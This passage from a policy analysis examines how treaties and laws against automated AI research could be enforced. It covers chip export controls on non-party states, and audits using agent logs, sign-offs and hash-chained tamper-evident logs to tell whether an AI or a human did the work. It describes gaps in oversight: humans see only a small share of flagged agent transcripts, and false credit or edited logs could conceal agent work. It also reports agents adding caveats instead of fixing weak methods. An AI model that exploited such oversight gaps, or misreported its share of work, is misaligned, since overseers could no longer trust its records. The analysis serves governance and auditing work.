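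The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars members from supplying non-members with the most dangerous chemicals it lists. Since 2000, the ban has covered a second list of chemicals that have more civilian uses. Even so, Egypt and North Korea have never joined.

The convention's more useful provision for AI research is Article VII, which requires each member to apply its criminal law to its own citizens anywhere in the world. The American statute used against Carol Anne Bond expressly covers Americans abroad. Under a similar clause for AI research, an American engineer who moved to a non-party country to run the sweep would still be breaking American law. The clause would work best against well-known researchers who hoped to come home. It wouldn't cover the non-party country's own citizens, and prosecutors would struggle to get evidence from a government that had chosen not to cooperate.

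The MIRI drafts would go much further. Scher and colleagues would add sanctions if their export controls on non-parties failed. Article XII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft authorises "protective actions" against any state, party or not, on credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to start. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They are a last resort. Except in emergencies, trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first.

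Article XII also says that parties may not treat such an action as provocative or retaliate against it. Under the Vienna Convention, that promise doesn't bind non-parties, which are the states most likely to be attacked, so they would be free to regard a strike as an act of war. The drafters rely on the right to self-defence in the UN Charter, but many states deny that it permits a strike before an attack is imminent. The threat of a strike might deter a government from building a huge data centre, but it would hardly be credible against a rented room with 16 chips, where nobody could show that the work was aimed at superintelligence.

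The American bills cover outsiders in less detail. Both would seek international agreements, and Khanna's would also call for targeted export controls to deter China and other adversaries from building dangerous AI, according to Stan. The new chip rule suggests what such pressure could look like. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them or put foreign companies on the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before dealing with those companies (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

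### How many chips non-party states would have

The disagreement depends largely on how many suitable chips are in states likely to stay out, and how fast that number could grow. Nobody knows which states those would be, but the available figures show that much depends on whether China joins.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for all other countries. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives power capacities for data centres of all kinds, projected to the end of 2026 for most regions. By its figures, about 28 percent of the total is outside the United States and China. Much of the AI hardware in other countries belongs to American companies, which the US government could order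 to stop serving certain customers. Five of these companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Suppose China and most other countries joined, leaving 1 percent of the world's chips in non-party states. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, so non-parties would have about 171,000. A developer would need only about 2,000 to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in two months. If the non-parties' stock kept growing at the recent global rate of 3.3 times a year, it would reach nearly 1.9 million in two years. If export controls stopped new deliveries, it would stay at about 171,000 and then shrink as chips failed. Controls could plausibly stop deliveries because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. They would be much less effective if China stayed out, since it already has far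 more chips and a growing chip industry of its own.

Even if China joined the agreement, the 171,000 chips in countries outside it would be enough for more than 10,000 clusters of the size the settings sweep needs, so chip controls would do little to limit small experiments in those countries.

Researchers could get better figures from the public database in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips are. They could compare chip imports before and after the November rule in the countries now hosting Chinese companies. If imports fell there and didn't rise elsewhere, supporters of a treaty would have good evidence that controls can keep large-scale AI work from moving. If the chips went to countries the rule doesn't name within a year, or if Chinese chips replaced them, the sceptics would have the better case.

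## Can anyone tell whether a human or an AI did the research?

A company that keeps its research at home can still credit an AI agent's work to people. This helps the company only under a rule aimed at automated research, such as Khanna's planned ban, because the other rules apply regardless of who does the work. Under Amodei's waiting period, an inspector would have to know which model did the work.

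Supporters of a ban on automated research expect a company's logs to show who did what, so Khanna would punish developers who disable logging. Sceptics answer that an engineer can always sign off on a machine's result. Her signature proves only that she accepted the result, not who produced it.

### Ideas, work and approval

Suppose the company credits three engineers with the settings sweep in the cheaper-training project. If an inspector asks who did each part, the company might truthfully answer that one engineer thought of varying those settings, an agent set up and ran the 400 training runs, and another engineer decided that the results were good enough to use. A ban has to specify which of these facts counts. If it applies wherever AI does most of the work, the company can't escape it by showing that an engineer had the idea. But having one engineer approve everything may be enough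 to escape a ban that applies only where no human directs or approves the work.

| Fact | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the idea | Prompts, messages and meeting notes | People discuss ideas aloud and may write them down later or never |
| Who did the work | Agent logs, code history and computing records | An agent often works through an engineer's account |
| Who approved it | Sign-offs in the company's systems, and interviews | A sign-off doesn't show that the person read anything |

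Agent logs are the most informative records, since they can contain the instructions an agent received, the commands it ran and the results it read. If an engineer told the agent to test five settings in a given order, the log shows that she designed the experiment. If she only told it to find cheaper settings, the agent designed it.

Code history is less reliable. Git, the most common system for tracking changes to code, stores an author's name with each change, but it takes that name from the computer's settings. If an AI agent works on an engineer's computer, Git can therefore record the agent's changes under her name without anyone intending to deceive.

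Computing records also show when each run started. The sweep occupies 16 chips for about 15 days, so if the runs take turns, a new one starts every 54 minutes, day and night. That doesn't prove an agent was in charge, because engineers have long used simple scripts to start runs while they sleep. But those scripts work through a list or follow a fixed rule. If the settings were chosen in response to earlier results in a way that no script on the company's systems can explain, an inspector could ask for the logs of whatever chose them.

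Interviews can mislead even when everyone is honest. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools are much better now, but there is little reason to think programmers have become better at judging how much of the work they did themselves.

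All of this evidence is much weaker if the developer keeps the only copy, as a frontier company does when it runs its own models. If a small firm rents its agents, the provider keeps logs that the firm can't alter, and a false claim that three engineers did the work would contradict them. False credit is therefore easier to expose at small firms than at frontier companies, but the reverse is true of task splitting.

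### How much of its research Anthropic credits to Claude

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how people and AI divide its research work. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's AI research on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would work with full autonomy, finding a problem, deciding what to do, developing and testing a solution, and putting it into use, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The scale comes from Epoch AI, which also listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each one.

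| What counts as AI's work | Share at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote, among all code merged | Over 80 percent (May 2026) |
| Research at AL3 or above | Over 90 percent (August 2026) |
| Research at AL4, where Claude leads | 26 percent (August 2026), up from under 1 percent in February |
| Research at AL5, with no human involvement | None |

These differences would matter in court because they would determine how much research a ban covers. A ban on research in which AI does large parts of the work would cover over 90 percent of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's own account. A ban on AI-led research would cover 26 percent, and a ban on fully autonomous research would cover none.

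Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-made work is risky. Claude may misjudge its own part in a project, especially if the engineers recorded little about theirs. The rise over six months is probably too large to be entirely due to rating errors, but the 26 percent figure could be fairly inaccurate.

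The boundary between AL3 and AL4 would be the hardest part of the index to use in a law, because it depends on how closely a person directs the work. An agent that follows a detailed plan and one that pursues a general goal may produce identical code. Anthropic publishes the index voluntarily and loses nothing by rating a project AL4. If AL4 were illegal, every developer would have a strong reason to rate the same project AL3.

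The code figure is easier to check, but it shows only who wrote the code, and it depends on which code is counted. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's leaders put Claude's share above 90 percent if scripts and experimental code count. Redwood Research guessed in a 2025 post that engineers might become less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. So three engineers could truthfully claim most of the ideas in a project even though an agent wrote nearly all of its code.

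Automatically recorded data can catch some mistakes in ratings like these. In a study of how people use its coding agent, Anthropic had a model read each session and classify its purpose, then checked the answers against automatic records, such as whether the session had added any lines of code. A similar check on the R&D index could correct a wrong rating of who wrote the code, but not of who had the idea, because that isn't recorded automatically.

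Human approval is also less informative than it sounds. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become Anthropic's bottleneck, and HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to the code. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of its agents' decisions from that month. If all of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies had each spent 160 hours that month checking those decisions, they would have had less than three seconds per decision.

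Anthropic's safety monitoring reflects this limit. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people see only the 50 or so with the highest priority. So when a company records that a human approved an agent's project, that person may have approved the plan or the result, but probably not each step. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act's request for the amount of work that no human reviewed would therefore need to define "review".

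### What agents did when people stayed out of the way

An experiment with two unpublished papers shows more clearly what people still contribute. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central research questions from two papers that other scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and credits for chips. The scientists who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

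The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the papers. They began with hypotheses similar to the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. When automated reviewers criticised their methods, they added caveats instead of trying another approach. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them, but neither paper came close to being accepted.

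Kirgis and colleagues recorded every human intervention, so we know that people wrote the questions, set the budgets, repaired a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Measured by hours of work, the projects were almost entirely automated. But people would normally judge when a question was properly answered, and the agents lacked that judgment.

If a company produces an excellent answer to an open-ended question, its claim that engineers directed the work is therefore plausible, at least if its agents are no better than those in the study. This reasoning helps much less with the cheaper-training project, because the sweep has a clear score (the computation needed to reach a given quality) and agents have already beaten human experts on tasks of this kind, including training small language models more efficiently. A good result from the sweep wouldn't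 suggest that a person had helped. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of frontier development consists of such tasks.

They also noticed an omission in OpenAI's documents. In July the company advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, doesn't mention this. OpenAI wasn't hiding this, but an inspector who relied on the system card would have missed it.

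### What patent offices and journals have learned

American patent law has long treated whoever conceived an invention as its inventor, even if others did some of the work. Conceiving an invention means forming a definite idea of the complete, working thing. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a case about patents on the use of AZT against HIV, government scientists had run the tests that showed the drug's promise. A federal appeals court held that they were not co-inventors under most of the patents, because Burroughs Wellcome's scientists already had the idea.

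The same court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be human. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor on two patent applications, and the Patent Office refused them. Under guidance the office issued in November 2025, AI is a tool, like laboratory equipment, and the test is whether a human conceived the invention.

Under patent law, an engineer who asks an agent for a cheaper training recipe hasn't conceived the recipe just by having that goal. If the agent finds it, there may be no inventor in the legal sense. But an applicant who admits that gets no patent, and the patent office normally accepts the names on the form. People therefore have the same reason to credit themselves with the agent's work as they would under a ban on automated research, and patent law mostly relies on rivals to challenge those claims later.

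When a court has to decide who invented something, an inventor's own testimony about who had the idea and when isn't enough without supporting evidence. Many laboratories therefore had a colleague who wasn't an inventor sign and date the pages of their notebooks. An AI regulator could likewise reject an engineer's claim to have designed an experiment unless a record from the time supports it.

Many scientific journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which tell authors to disclose how they used AI and don't allow AI to be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Many authors apparently don't disclose their AI use. The American Association for Cancer Research reported in 2025 that a detector had found probable AI-generated text in 23 percent of the abstracts submitted to its journals in 2024. Fewer than a quarter of these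 abstracts' authors had disclosed it, although the journals required them to.

Another method can estimate how common AI use is without identifying who used it. In 2025 Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more frequent after chatbots appeared. They estimated that at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 had been written or edited with a language model. An inspector could use a similar estimate to detect that a company's staff were under-reporting AI use, but not to decide which project to investigate.

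Text detectors examine individual documents, and their accuracy varies widely. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested newer detectors in 2025 and found that the best commercial one made almost no mistakes on longer passages, while an open-source one did far worse.

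Even a perfect AI-text detector would be of little use for attributing research, because it would show only whether a human or an AI wrote the text. It would flag a project if engineers ran the experiments and an agent wrote the report, but not if an agent ran the experiments and an engineer wrote the report herself.

### Signatures and logs

A law could also make individuals personally liable for false claims. After accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the violation is wilful. Scher suggests a similar system for high-risk AI organisations, in which at least five employees from different divisions would regularly attest that no restricted research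 was under way or planned. He considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

HealthSouth, an American hospital company, illustrates the strength and weakness of certification. In 2003 a former finance chief, Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to crimes that included falsely certifying the accounts. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had also certified them, but he argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him. An executive at an AI company could make the same defence more easily, since she might be certifying the work of thousands of agents she had never supervised.

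The wording of the statement would matter a lot. An engineer could truthfully sign that she was responsible for the sweep even if an AI ran it, but a statement that she chose the settings for at least 360 of the 400 runs could be checked against logs. Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime to falsify a record with intent to obstruct a federal investigation, again with a maximum sentence of 20 years. If a federal agency enforced the ban, this offence could already cover a company that named three engineers in its records to mislead inspectors.

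An article in the National Law Review recommends a rule that wouldn't depend on who did the work. Companies would need documented human approval before a model could modify itself or build its successor, and a named senior person would answer for the model's conduct, as brokers already do for automated trading. The signature that sceptics complain about would then be useful, because the signer would accept the blame whether or not she did the work. The rule is better suited to supervising automated research than to banning it, since it lets the research continue with a person in charge.

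Logs can contradict a false signature only if nobody has rewritten them. A tamper-evident log guards against this by giving each entry a short fingerprint, called a hash, which also depends on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and *H* is a function whose output changes unpredictably when its input changes at all. If someone alters entry 200 in a log of 10,000, every fingerprint from there onwards changes. A company could send its latest fingerprint to a regulator every hour. At an audit, the regulator could recalculate the fingerprints and detect any later change, without having held the company's secrets in the meantime. Web browsers already rely on public logs with similar protection to expose wrongly issued security certificates.

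The fingerprints don't show that an entry was true when the company made it, or that the log includes all the work. An inspector could look for missing work by comparing the logs with the total use of the company's chips. But a company with 100,000 chips would have 36 million chip-hours available in 15 days, and the sweep would use 5,760 of them, or 0.016 percent. Even if the logs and the chip records agreed to within 1 percent, the gap could hide more than 60 such sweeps.

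A company's spending is another rough check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labour. If a company claimed that people still did most of its research while its spending on running models grew much faster than its payroll, an inspector would have reason to ask why. Serving more customers could also explain the increase, so the company would have to report its research spending separately.

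### Comparing claims with independent logs

An audit could test whether any of this works. For a few hundred finished tasks, a cooperating company would state who had the idea, who did the work and who approved it. Auditors who hadn't seen those statements would answer the same questions from logs that the company couldn't edit. At a small firm, the logs would come from the agent provider and the cloud company. At a frontier company, embedded evaluators would have to receive a copy of the logs as the agents worked, because a copy handed over months later would depend on the company's honesty.

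To measure the auditors' mistakes, the company should randomly assign some new tasks to engineers working without AI, engineers directing agents step by step, or agents given only a goal. The organisers would then know the right answers. The results should give separate error rates for ideas, work and approval. The company should agree beforehand that the auditors may publish all the error rates, even if the logs stay secret, to avoid redactions like those in METR's study of Anthropic.

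Routine inspections could be fairly small if false claims were common. Suppose agents did 10 percent of the tasks a company credits to people, and auditors could always tell. A random sample of 30 tasks would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false claim. If only 1 percent of the claims were false, the chance would fall to 26 percent, and auditors would need to sample about 300 tasks to raise it to 95 percent.

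If auditors can reliably tell who did the work but not who had the idea, a ban should depend on who did the work. If they can tell only by checking independently held logs, the law would have to require those logs, since a signature without them would prove little. And if they can't distinguish an agent that an engineer directs from one whose work she merely approves, legislatures can't enforce a ban that exempts human-directed research. They would have to forbid the research to everyone or allow it under supervision.
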